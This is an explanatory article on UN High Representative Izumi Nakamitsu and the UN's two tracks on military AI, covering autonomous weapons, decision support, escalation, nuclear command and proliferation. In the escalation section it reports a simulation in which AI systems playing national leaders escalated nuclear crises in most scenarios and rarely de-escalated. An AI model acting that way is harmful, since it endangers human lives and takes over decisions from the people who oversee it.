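# Izumi Nakamitsu and the UN's work on military AI beyond autonomous weapons

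## Nakamitsu's office and the two UN debates on military AI

Izumi Nakamitsu is the United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, the UN's senior official for arms control. She took up the post on 1 May 2017 and has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) in warfare since her first weeks in office. Her early remarks were mostly about autonomous weapons, which attack without further human action. She later also addressed other military uses of AI, such as software that advises commanders. UN diplomats call the whole field "AI in the military domain", shortened here to "military AI". It includes logistics, intelligence, targeting and command. States debate autonomous weapons in one UN process and the rest of military AI in another, and Nakamitsu's office serves both.

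UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose Nakamitsu to succeed Kim Won-soo of the Republic of Korea. Her background was largely in crisis work. The UN announcement *Secretary-General Appoints Izumi Nakamitsu of Japan High Representative for Disarmament Affairs* lists senior posts in the UN's development programme and peacekeeping department, a professorship in Tokyo, and field work for the refugee agency in the former Yugoslavia, Turkey and northern Iraq. She still held the disarmament post in November 2026, a few weeks before Guterres was to leave office.

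A 2008 bulletin from the UN Secretary-General, *Organization of the Office for Disarmament Affairs*, sets out Nakamitsu's duties as High Representative. She runs the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), answers to the Secretary-General, advises him on arms control and represents him when he requires it. She also analyses developments for policymakers and does "appropriate advocacy work to advance the disarmament agenda". Her staff watch for emerging problems and recommend responses to the Secretary-General. They also help states negotiate and service meetings of treaty conferences, expert groups and the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security.

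Nakamitsu can therefore raise a subject with governments, convene discussions of it, have papers drafted and argue in public. The bulletin gives her no vote in the bodies her staff support and no authority over any state. Governments decide whether there will be a treaty, a new forum or even a new report.

### One strike, two kinds of system

The difference between the two debates is whether a person or a machine makes the decisions in an attack. Suppose an army is hunting a mobile rocket launcher behind the front line.

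In the first version, the army uses a decision-support system, software that analyses data and offers a human commander assessments, targets or courses of action. The software searches images from drones and satellites, marks a vehicle on a farm track as a probable launcher and adds it to a list of proposed targets, perhaps with a suggested weapon. An analyst looks at the entry, a commander approves the strike, and a gun crew fires.

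In the second version, the commander launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles with a warhead on board, and sets it to attack launchers of that type within a certain area over the next two hours. The munition's sensors detect the vehicle, its software matches the vehicle to the target description, and it dives. The commander had decided what type of target to attack and where, but no one proposed or approved this particular vehicle as a target. The munition is an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

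States have argued for years over the exact definition of autonomous weapons. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on wording that covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In a working paper a month earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called the draft definition workable and principled and urged states not to narrow it (ICRC, 2026).

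Aurel Sari is less sure that the agreed definition settles much. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Sari compares the agreed words with earlier drafts, which spoke of "functionally integrated" components. Under the drafts, a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The agreed phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, a sensor may detect a target, a program may check it and another unit may attack it, and those roles can change from one engagement to the next. Sari argues that the definition, read literally, could include assets that are merely capable of contributing to such a chain. States might then have to put them through the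 legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. The chair of the expert group told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, which Sari thinks is open to question.

This matters for decision support because the program that listed the launcher for an analyst in the first version could, if connected differently, send the same coordinates directly to a munition. The two strikes are easy to distinguish in principle, but they may use identical software, and a person who approves whatever appears on the list adds little judgment to the first version.

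### Why there are two tracks

The older debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose parties meet in Geneva. They have considered autonomous weapons since 2014, and in a formal setting since 2017, as Nakamitsu recalled in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Global Peace and Security* (2019), an interview with Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs. In 2023 they asked their expert group to work out, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be a treaty. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the Netherlands, as chair, then put forward a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiating from,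 and a year later more than 70 states held that view.

The group adopted its report, with the definition quoted above, on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement, by 128 countries, to 5 September. In November the Convention's review conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations at once, but any single party could block negotiations under the consensus rule.

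The General Assembly in New York, where no single state has a veto, also has separate resolutions on autonomous weapons. Envoy's *Navigating the Future of Warfare* reports that Austria took one such draft to the First Committee to start informal consultations. The 2026 resolution had the support of 163 states, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

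None of this gave states a place to discuss the rest of military AI. The Geneva group's mandate covers emerging technologies "in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". That excludes programs that schedule fuel convoys or help officers interpret a missile warning. On the ordinary reading, it also excludes programs that recommend targets to a commander who then decides. In *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, sorts military applications under six headings. Only one is "advanced autonomy", and the others include command and control, intelligence, logistics and training.

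The UN had no forum for these uses until recently. The Assembly had passed several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI, but according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, it first took up military uses at the session that opened in 2024. Before that, interested governments discussed them in smaller groups outside the UN, such as the REAIM summits (on "Responsible AI in the Military Domain"). In resolution 79/239, the Assembly kept the subject separate from autonomous weapons, asking the Secretary-General for a report that would concentrate on other areas.

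Because the two debates are separate, states that disagree in Geneva about banning a class of weapon can still share what they know about testing software or training officers. The disadvantage is that delegates in each forum can leave issues near the boundary, above all targeting software, to the other.

### How an Assembly resolution works

Much of the newer track consists of General Assembly resolutions. One or more states write a draft and look for co-sponsors. Drafts on disarmament go first to the First Committee, where every UN member has a vote. The committee votes on the draft and, if it approves, recommends it to the full Assembly, called the plenary, which votes again. Since the same states sit in both, the second vote seldom reverses the first, though the numbers can shift. Resolution 79/239 took this route, and the Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024.

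The resolution does not oblige any state to change what its armed forces do. *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, by ECDPM, a European think tank on international cooperation, calls it non-binding but "a significant political signal". It puts little pressure on governments, except that those that voted in favour may find it awkward to argue the opposite later.

The Assembly can, however, use a resolution to ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, write a report or arrange a meeting. Under the 2008 bulletin, Nakamitsu's office assists him with such mandates in disarmament. Resolution 79/239 led to such a report in 2025.

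Any party to the Convention can block a result by objecting, but what the parties do agree on may become a treaty that binds those who ratify it. A majority in the Assembly can adopt a text over the objections of the strongest military powers, but those powers can then ignore it.

### Her statements on AI up to 2023

Nakamitsu gave her first substantial speech on the subject five weeks into the job, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 7 June 2017. According to a summary by the host, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2017), she said that weapons able to select and engage targets independently already existed. AI would make fighting faster and more precise, she said, but could have "massive damaging consequences" because such systems are unpredictable. She argued that growing distance between a weapon's user and its target lowers the threshold for violence. She also said, more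 broadly, that there are "currently no multilateral standards or regulations covering military AI applications", but the remedy she proposed was narrower. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Concern from the United Nations*, she backed the Convention's talks and left it to states to decide how much human control they would accept over a weapon's lethal functions, and whether that needed a treaty.

That October, her office and Kazakhstan's mission extended the discussion to nuclear weapons with an event on AI, hypersonic technology and outer space. *The Effect of New Technologies on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament* (2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, briefly reports that she stressed the need for stronger disarmament structures and new ones, given the pace of development. It records nothing from her specifically about AI in nuclear command.

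Nakamitsu wrote about that first year in *Making Sure Artificial intelligence is Harnessed for Good*, an op-ed of 18 April 2018 that XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions, also published. She admitted that she had not been "well-versed in the nuances of AI" when she started, and credited the Geneva summit with showing her what was at stake. She looked beyond autonomous weapons, writing that AI could transform "decision-making structures" as well as weapons, and named command and control systems "and possibly even" nuclear arsenals among its military applications. She also listed possible responses, from industry codes of conduct and transparency measures to binding treaties "if necessary". But the legal questions she spelled out concerned autonomous weapons, and the Convention was the only UN forum she named for discussing applications of AI.

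In an interview that December, Nakamitsu was asked about an arms race driven by algorithms, and she again talked about human control over weapons and the Geneva talks. Decision support did not come up. She was aware of military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons, since the op-ed had listed them eight months earlier. But no process dealt with those uses, and because her office's work is to service such processes, she had little to report.

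On 21 September 2022 Nakamitsu spoke at a side event on how armed forces can use AI responsibly, a wider subject than autonomous weapons (*Remarks by High Representative for Disarmament Affairs at side event*, 2022). In 2023 she worked on both subjects. She attended the first REAIM summit in The Hague, where the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs photographed her with other officials, and on 6 March she addressed the Convention's expert group on autonomous weapons. In October, according to UNODA's list, she spoke at another side event on responsible military AI and sent a message on autonomous weapons and AI to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the association of national parliaments. In December she called for responsible military use of AI at a conference held by the UN and the Republic of Korea.

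Governments were further behind. In *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* (October 2025), Nakamitsu recalled that AI had still been "relatively new to many States" in 2023.

### Whose view is it?

News reports often attribute statements by Nakamitsu, Guterres or a government to "the UN". Her statements are easy to misattribute because part of her job is to speak for the Secretary-General. In May 2017 she sent the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots a letter expressing concern that technology "may outpace normative deliberations". The campaign noted that she wrote it on Guterres's behalf, so the concern is his official position.

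Nakamitsu's wording in interviews usually shows whether she is giving her own view or reporting someone else's. In one answer in December 2018, she said that she remained hopeful about keeping humans in control of force, that Secretary-General Guterres "has stated" that machines with the power to take human life should be banned, and that several states shared his position. Quoting her as demanding a ban would go beyond what she said there. She drew a similar distinction in November 2026, when she told reporters that, in her own judgement, the Geneva outcome was a "significant achievement". She then, according to the Associated Press, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", citing Guterres's hopes for a legally binding deal that year.

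Nakamitsu answers to the Secretary-General, so the two are unlikely to disagree openly. When both give the same warning about military AI, they are expressing one institutional position, which should not count as two independent assessments.

Official reports need more careful attribution. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (United Nations, 2025) appeared under the Secretary-General's name, but its opening summary describes a consolidation of what states submitted, "without prejudice to their individual positions". If a passage in that consolidation lists faster decisions as a benefit of AI, some governments made the claim and UN staff condensed it. That does not mean Guterres or Nakamitsu has endorsed the claim, and nobody has tested it. The annex prints states' submissions, so readers can check which government said what. Conclusions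 that the Secretary-General draws in his own name can fairly be quoted as his.

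## The risks Nakamitsu describes: decision support, escalation, nuclear command and proliferation

Nakamitsu gave an interview on AI and war on 21 September 2026. The introduction to Newsweek Japan's *AIは戦争をどう変えるのか* ("How will AI change war?") describes a move from generative AI to "agentic" systems, which make plans and act on them, and mentions the possibility of machines that surpass human intelligence. The interviewer then reports that Nakamitsu feels a strong sense of crisis because these advances are arriving while great-power rivalry is already making the world less secure. The description of agentic AI is the magazine's, and the passage doesn't attribute to her any forecast of what such systems will do in war.

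In her speeches and briefings from 2025 and 2026, Nakamitsu says much more about nuclear weapons than about conventional combat, where armed forces already use AI to choose targets.

### Decision support

Nakamitsu has said little about how a decision-support system might lead a commander into a bad strike. On 16 October 2025 she told diplomats in New York that "responsibility by design", which means building ethics and legal compliance into a system throughout its life, deserved more of their attention. She did not discuss targeting software. In June 2026 she opened the Geneva meeting on military AI with a video message. She asked how to turn engagement into action, build trust and include everyone with a stake, according to *Informal exchanges in Geneva on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), by Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. Those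 questions are about diplomacy, so the case against decision support has to come from other people.

They are concerned that a person can approve every strike and still decide very little. Software can propose targets faster than people can check them, and a reviewer who finds that most proposals are sound begins to trust the list. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The reviewer can then approve a wrong target because it looks much like a right one.

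Suppose software sends a reviewer 200 target recommendations during a ten-hour shift, and 5% of them are wrong. The reviewer has three minutes for each, without breaks, and will see 10 wrong ones. If the software sends 400 at the same error rate, the time falls to 90 seconds and the number of wrong ones rises to 20. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors when given three minutes but only half when given 90 seconds, two wrong targets get through with 200 recommendations and ten with 400. Doubling the output would then produce five times as many mistakes. A reviewer who approved everything unread would still be right 95% of the time, and might not notice a problem for a long while.

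In April 2025, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group in the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told the Secretary-General that faster target generation makes human judgment impossible or "de facto, meaningless" (ICRAC, 2025). The group also doubted the data behind the targets. Software that looks for people, unlike software that looks for launchers, may depend on loose categories such as "affiliates" of an armed group. If nobody has settled who counts as an affiliate, a 5% error rate has no clear meaning. ICRAC also calls the military case for speed circular, because the race to automate creates the need for speed that armies cite to justify automation.

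There is some evidence from recent wars, but little of it could fill in the numbers above. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) write in *AI: Seek and Destroy* that human oversight of Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems, often amounts to a "multi-second rubber stamp". Their account is secondary and relies on the systems' critics.

Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting program, helped American forces identify targets during the US-Israeli airstrikes on Iran from February to April 2026. World Policy Conference's *How AI speeds "kill chain" in US attacks on Iran* links AI in that campaign to a shorter "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Klare's report shows that a major power now relies on such software in a large air campaign. He does not say how many targets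 Maven proposed or how long anyone spent checking them, so his report cannot establish how careful the human review was.

Governments that want these systems respond that better awareness can spare civilians. In *Pathways to Action* (2026), the outcome text of the latest REAIM summit, states say that military AI "when appropriately applied" can improve the protection of civilians and support better-informed decisions. UNIDIR says software could include detailed assessments of proportionality, the legal test of whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. For example, a program might warn an officer that a proposed target is next to a clinic the officer had overlooked.

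This is a serious argument, because the fair comparison is with human analysts, who also make mistakes. Suppose analysts without the software would have found 50 targets in the same shift and got 10% of them wrong. The software's 5% error rate is lower, but it found 200 targets, so 10 are wrong before review instead of five. The effect on civilian safety depends on whether the army uses the software to choose the same number of targets more carefully or to strike many more. Neither the REAIM text nor UNIDIR's summary includes a measured case of lives saved.

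Japan adopted a policy in November 2026 that tries to combine speed and control. According to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), the ministry will use more AI to speed up decisions, while "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". This makes humans responsible for mistakes, but they would need a further rule, such as a minimum review time or a cap on recommendations per officer, to have a real chance of catching them.

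### Escalation

Nakamitsu has spoken more directly about escalation, a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict that neither side may intend. In her speech of 8 October, *Keynote remarks at the NTI Event* (2025), she said that the risk of nuclear use was higher than at any time since the depths of the Cold War. She blamed geostrategic tensions and "rapid technological change", which together raised "the prospects for mistake, miscalculation, and escalation". She did not mention AI in that speech, but on 29 April 2026, in *Tilling the Frozen Ground for a Disarmament Spring* (2026), she said that AI, cyber capabilities and space systems may "introduce new pathways for escalation", without describing those pathways.

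Other people mention the loss of time to decide more often than any other risk Nakamitsu describes. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reports on a panel at an Asian defence summit. On this account, deterrence depends on leaders being able to assess information and consult allies before they act. AI systems can identify a target and recommend a response faster than any human can oversee them. A government that expects its rival to move at that speed has a reason to shorten its own deliberations.

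Misread signals and technical faults then make matters worse. For example, two hostile states might each use software to watch the other's forces. The first state holds an exercise, and the second state's software rates it as preparation for an attack. The second state disperses its missiles as a precaution, which the first state's software rates as preparation to fire. At that moment a technical fault disables one of the first state's satellite links, and its officers, who have just received the warning, suspect jamming. They raise the alert level, which seems to confirm the second state's original rating. Both governments have responded to real events, but their reactions have hidden the original mistake, and each side may have had only minutes to look for it.

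No war is known to have begun this way, but researchers at King's College London ran a simulation in which several AI systems played national leaders in a nuclear crisis. According to World Policy Conference, tensions rose to a level that could have led to full-scale nuclear war in about three-quarters of 21 scenarios, and the systems showed little tendency to defuse the crisis. No human leader could overrule the systems in the simulation, so the result bears most directly on governments that hand decisions to a model. It is weaker evidence about software that only advises, but such software is still dangerous if it is biased towards escalation and a leader has no time to question its advice.

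Crises can also escalate without AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 escalated within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, and it does not attribute the escalation to AI. Cases like this make it hard to say how much risk the software adds.

Software that interprets signals more accurately could also prevent a war if leaders would otherwise misjudge each other because their information is poor. An analysis that takes two minutes instead of twenty leaves eighteen more for a telephone call. UNIDIR lists unintended escalation as a risk and faster, better decisions as a benefit, and the same program can have both effects. A leader who fears a first strike may use the time saved to act sooner. The benefit is most likely where the two sides have some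 other reason to wait, such as a working hotline.

To address that problem, Nakamitsu recommended in her October speech launch notifications, "robust crisis communications" and agreements against escalation, perhaps including a promise not to interfere with each other's command systems. She said that Cold War measures were a useful "playbook" but that current technology might require new ones. A year later, she was especially concerned about the shortage of mechanisms to stop a crisis once misunderstanding or miscalculation had started it, according to Newsweek Japan's *核兵器は「究極の安全保障」なのか* ("Are nuclear weapons the 'ultimate security'?"), the second part of her September 2026 interview.

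### Nuclear command

Nakamitsu's clearest appeal about AI beyond autonomous weapons concerned nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits orders. On 16 October 2025, she said that states should use "every available forum" to address "the alarming potential convergence of AI with nuclear weapons". She named the General Assembly and the review process of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 treaty meant to stop the spread of nuclear arms and promote disarmament. In the same speech, she cited the Secretary-General's position that nuclear weapons must stay under human control until states eliminate them.

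At a briefing on 24 April 2026, three days before the treaty's review conference opened, a reporter asked Nakamitsu whether members would discuss AI there. Inter Press Service's *'Significant Stress' as UN Prepares for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Conference* (2026) quotes her reply that governments were "beginning" to discuss it "on different platforms", and reports that more consultations would follow in Geneva. She added that awareness was growing that "obviously humans have to retain oversight". The article also suggests that the conference might not be the right forum, but that sentence is the reporter's and does not prove that she had given up her October position. Five days after the briefing, she included AI among the challenges facing the treaty.

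AI could do harm in nuclear command well before anyone let a machine launch a missile. Early-warning software might report an attack that is not happening. Developers have no data from real missile exchanges between nuclear powers to train it on, so they must rely on tests and simulations. In March 2026, Inter Press Service raised the difficulty of building confidence in machine learning where "a single error could have irreversible consequences". A president with a few minutes to respond to such a warning keeps full formal control over the decision, but automation bias can still lead to a poor choice, for the same reason that it affects the reviewer of a target list.

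AI outside the command system could also affect launch decisions. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, warns that AI may erode "second-strike confidence", a state's belief that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. If a government believed that a rival's software could find its hidden submarines or mobile launchers, it might conclude that it had to fire early or lose its weapons, even if the software did not work. Garcia is one of the experts on the Global Commission whose report Nakamitsu welcomed when she made her October appeal.

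The General Assembly took up the subject that autumn and passed Resolution 80/23 in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) describes it as the first resolution on AI and nuclear risk. In the operative paragraphs, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that incorporate AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines saying that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other states how they ensure this. The resolution does not call for removing AI from nuclear command.

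Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons or are widely thought to have them: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted no. China, India and Pakistan, the other nuclear-armed states, were not among the nine. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the opponents but does not give reasons for the votes or identify the abstainers.

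The wording suggests possible objections, though this is inference and not a record of what governments said. The demand covers whole command systems, far more than the decision to launch. A government might also resist publishing doctrine it prefers to keep secret, even though the resolution protects national security when it asks states to share information. A vote against this text is therefore poor evidence that a state wants machines to make launch decisions. France and the United Kingdom neither opposed nor abstained on the general resolution on military AI at the same meeting, so the nuclear text seems to have raised a separate problem, at least for them.

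Supporters of AI in early warning can argue that it would make human control more meaningful. Software that sorted sensor data quickly and recognised a false alarm would give a leader more time to think. Using AI this way is compatible with the resolution as long as people can question the output and compare it with independent evidence. It is much harder to defend if the same model interprets every sensor, because a single fault could then introduce the same error into all the evidence.

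SpaceWar reported at the start of the NPT conference that some countries were calling for human control over nuclear weapons, but the conference ended without consensus on an outcome document. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February. Perry World House still sees more room for agreement on AI in the nuclear domain than on many other nuclear or AI questions, and is looking for measures that both the United States and China might accept. The vote on resolution 80/23 suggests that a promise limited to launch decisions would have a better chance than a demand covering entire command systems.

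### Proliferation

When Nakamitsu talks about proliferation, she usually means the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. At the April briefing she rejected "the wrong narrative that more nuclear weapon states would guarantee our security". That argument did not involve AI. She has said little about the spread of military AI itself, though in October 2025 she reported that the Secretary-General wanted states to examine the blurred line between civilian and military AI.

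The line is blurred because much of the software is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A program that recognises vehicles for a traffic authority can recognise them for an army. It may need new training data and a connection to a drone, but this can happen without the developer intending it or knowing about it. Software is also harder to stop at a border than a missile, which an inspector may find, because a copy can be sent across in seconds while the owner keeps the original.

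Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* points out that armed forces may adopt civilian technology without suitable testing or safeguards. A model that performs well on city streets may fail on a battlefield full of smoke and damaged vehicles. The Canadian peace group also warns that non-state armed groups could obtain some of these tools. Such groups may have no lawyers or test engineers to tell them when a system is unsafe, and an arms control agreement between governments would not bind them directly. UNIDIR shares the concern about non-state actors and recommends that states manage military AI throughout its life, including its retirement. That could reduce leaks from military stocks but would do little about programs that anyone can download.

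An AI model might help someone with limited training understand technical literature on biological or other mass-casualty weapons, or help a specialist solve a problem that would otherwise have stopped the work. The person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. How much danger AI adds depends on which of these obstacles it removes. States at the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul addressed the danger in their text, which, according to China Daily (2024), called for preventing terrorist groups and other actors from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction.

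Nakamitsu has not made a detailed argument about AI and biological weapons in her recent speeches. In October 2025 she noted only that the Secretary-General's call to assess AI's effects on disarmament agreements extended to "other weapons of mass destruction".

The vehicle-recognition program is also useful to the traffic authority, and controls strict enough to keep such dual-use software from every militia would probably keep it from many civilian users too. AI may also help enforce existing treaties. Nakamitsu said in April 2026 that AI and other new technologies "may both benefit and complicate verification", the process of checking that states keep their commitments. An inspector could use software to search thousands of satellite images for an undeclared nuclear site, but a government hiding such a site could use AI to fabricate images that mislead the inspector.

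## From the REAIM summits to resolution 79/239

Governments had begun to discuss these risks together in February 2023, when the Netherlands held the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The Republic of Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024. That autumn the two hosts submitted a draft resolution on military AI to the General Assembly, which adopted it in December as resolution 79/239.

### The three summits

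Policymakers, military practitioners and outside experts attended the summit in The Hague, which produced a Call to Action on the risks and opportunities of military AI. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) reports that 58 states endorsed it. The United States was one of them. Accounts differ on whether China was another. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters story from 2026, leaves China out of the endorsements at both early summits, but news reports from The Hague in 2023 counted it among the signatories.

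In Seoul, 63 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action. The United States was again among them, but China was not. The Blueprint's 20 points are addressed to companies, academics and civil society as well as to states. The Blueprint gives particular attention to five uses of AI: weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations (REAIM, 2024).

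The Blueprint asks states to adopt national strategies, standards or laws on military AI, to develop legal reviews and to keep harmful capabilities away from "irresponsible actors". Under the Blueprint, people remain responsible for the effects of AI and can never transfer that responsibility to a machine. Personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces. On nuclear weapons, states should keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on use. The word "informing" would extend that control beyond the launch order to the analysis of a missile warning.

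States promised much less in the Blueprint than they recommended. They used the word "commit" three times, each time to promise more dialogue or to offer help to countries with less expertise. The Blueprint also reassures governments that work on responsible AI need not hamper military research.

Spain held the third summit in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026, after the organisers postponed it from September 2025. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 signed the outcome text at the summit. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 later that month, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states on the list, which does not include China, India, Israel, Russia or the United States. RSIS called the declaration the first REAIM text without the support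 of either the United States or China.

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites several delegates as saying that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) is hardly more demanding than the Blueprint, but it is more practical. It recommends audit trails, incident reporting and a senior official in each country to coordinate responsible use. It also recommends that decision-support systems "support, not replace" human judgement, and that the degree of human involvement take account of training and fatigue. Unlike the Blueprint, it does not mention nuclear weapons.

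The UN had some involvement in REAIM. According to UNIDIR (2026), the institute advised successive host governments and led sessions in A Coruña on putting the principles into practice. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit and thinks any such summit would have to produce something other than another document.

### The Global Commission and Nakamitsu's assessment

The Dutch foreign ministry used the 2023 summit to launch the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The commission had 17 other members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and an advisory group of about 30 experts. From July 2024 they met in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe. The commissioners take sole responsibility for the report's conclusions, but the Dutch, Korean, Spanish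 and British governments, several of which backed REAIM, commented on drafts.

*Responsible by Design* appeared in September 2025, and Korea used a Security Council debate that month to present it. The commissioners made five core recommendations:

- Turn legal and ethical principles into detailed guidance that identifies unlawful uses of AI.
- Agree, "at a legally binding level", that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons.
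- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, with training and rigorous testing behind them.
- Set up a permanent dialogue among governments, industry and civil society.
- Create a network of experts to help states that lack their own.

The nuclear recommendation is looser than its heading suggests. Its explanation lets states act through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement", and a government can usually withdraw a policy declaration at any time. The proposal for a dialogue is more concrete. The dialogue could start as a yearly REAIM meeting and later move to an existing secretariat or into the UN.

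In her speech at the report's launch in October 2025, Nakamitsu singled out five contributions. She called the guidance on the full life cycle of AI systems "much needed" and credited the report with explaining technical ideas in a way that policymakers could follow. The third and fourth were responsibility by design and the Commission's guardrails and red lines. She gave her warmest praise to the fifth, the permanent dialogue, which she found "especially welcome" and compared with a recommendation by the Secretary-General.

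Nakamitsu was listing the commissioners' red lines when she said that the report contains a prohibition on using AI to "autonomously select and engage targets", identifies uses that undermine human rights and democratic principles, and stresses the need to keep AI out of nuclear decision-making. She did call these guardrails "critical". Her summary of the nuclear red line is broader than the core recommendation, which would allow a president to use AI to assess a warning and then make the decision alone, even though AI would still be part of nuclear decision-making.

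She spoke as a guest at the report's launch and did not criticise it. She told the commissioners to concentrate on implementation and urged states to consider which recommendations they could take forward in UN forums.

### From Seoul to New York

Korea was working with Nakamitsu's office on the subject before it hosted its own summit. The two-day UN–Korea conference where she spoke in December 2023 brought about 150 people to Geneva to discuss the governance of military AI. Korea also paid for a follow-up paper by two members of her office's technology unit, who wrote in their own names and not for the office. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024) came out in June 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and set out three options: the UN's existing disarmament bodies, a new UN agency, or initiatives outside the UN such as REAIM.

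The Netherlands and Korea chose the first of those options and introduced their draft in the First Committee that autumn. More than 60 delegations co-sponsored it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Summit hosts decide whom to invite, but the Korean delegate said the aim of the draft was to bring many countries into the discussion.

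Some of the Seoul Blueprint's wording reappears in the resolution. Both texts list an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. Both also refer to measures "that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force", with only a difference in spelling. But the resolution does not name REAIM or the two subjects on which the Blueprint was most specific, decision-support systems and nuclear weapons.

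### What the Assembly agreed

In paragraph 1 of the resolution, the Assembly affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The life cycle runs from "pre-design" through testing, sale and use to decommissioning. If an army buys software that proposes targets, for example, and lawyers review it only when an officer is about to approve a strike, it is too late to ask whether its training data prepared it to distinguish civilians from fighters. Under the life-cycle approach, that question comes up when the software is designed and bought.

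However, under the paragraph, international law applies only "to matters governed by it", which is true of any law. The Assembly did not decide which rules apply to a programmer or a procurement office, and it created no new duty for either.

In the resolution, the Assembly acknowledges an "urgent need" to address autonomous weapons, welcomes progress in the Geneva expert group on those weapons, and refers to the need for "complementarity" between that group's debate and the one on the "broader security implications" of military AI. The Assembly does not explain how to achieve this. The resolution's description of military AI includes weapons as well as systems that support operations, so the two subjects overlap.

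The Assembly set out the division of labour in paragraph 7, where it asked the Secretary-General to seek states' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Governments could still bring up autonomous weapons in their replies. The Secretary-General was to summarise the replies, catalogue "existing and emerging normative proposals" and report to the next session.

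Paragraph 8 extends the invitation to regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. Their views go into the annex in the original language, but paragraph 7 requires a summary only of states' views. A campaign group's argument could therefore appear in an official UN document but not in the part that most delegates read.

### The vote

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024, three weeks after its resolution on autonomous weapons. It had waited for its budget committee to consider the cost of the text. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 10-Year Action Plan for Landlocked Developing Countries, Cybercrime Treaty* lists the text among the drafts that required spending. The vote was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *55a sesión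 plenaria* (2024). Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China, India, Israel and the United States voted in favour.

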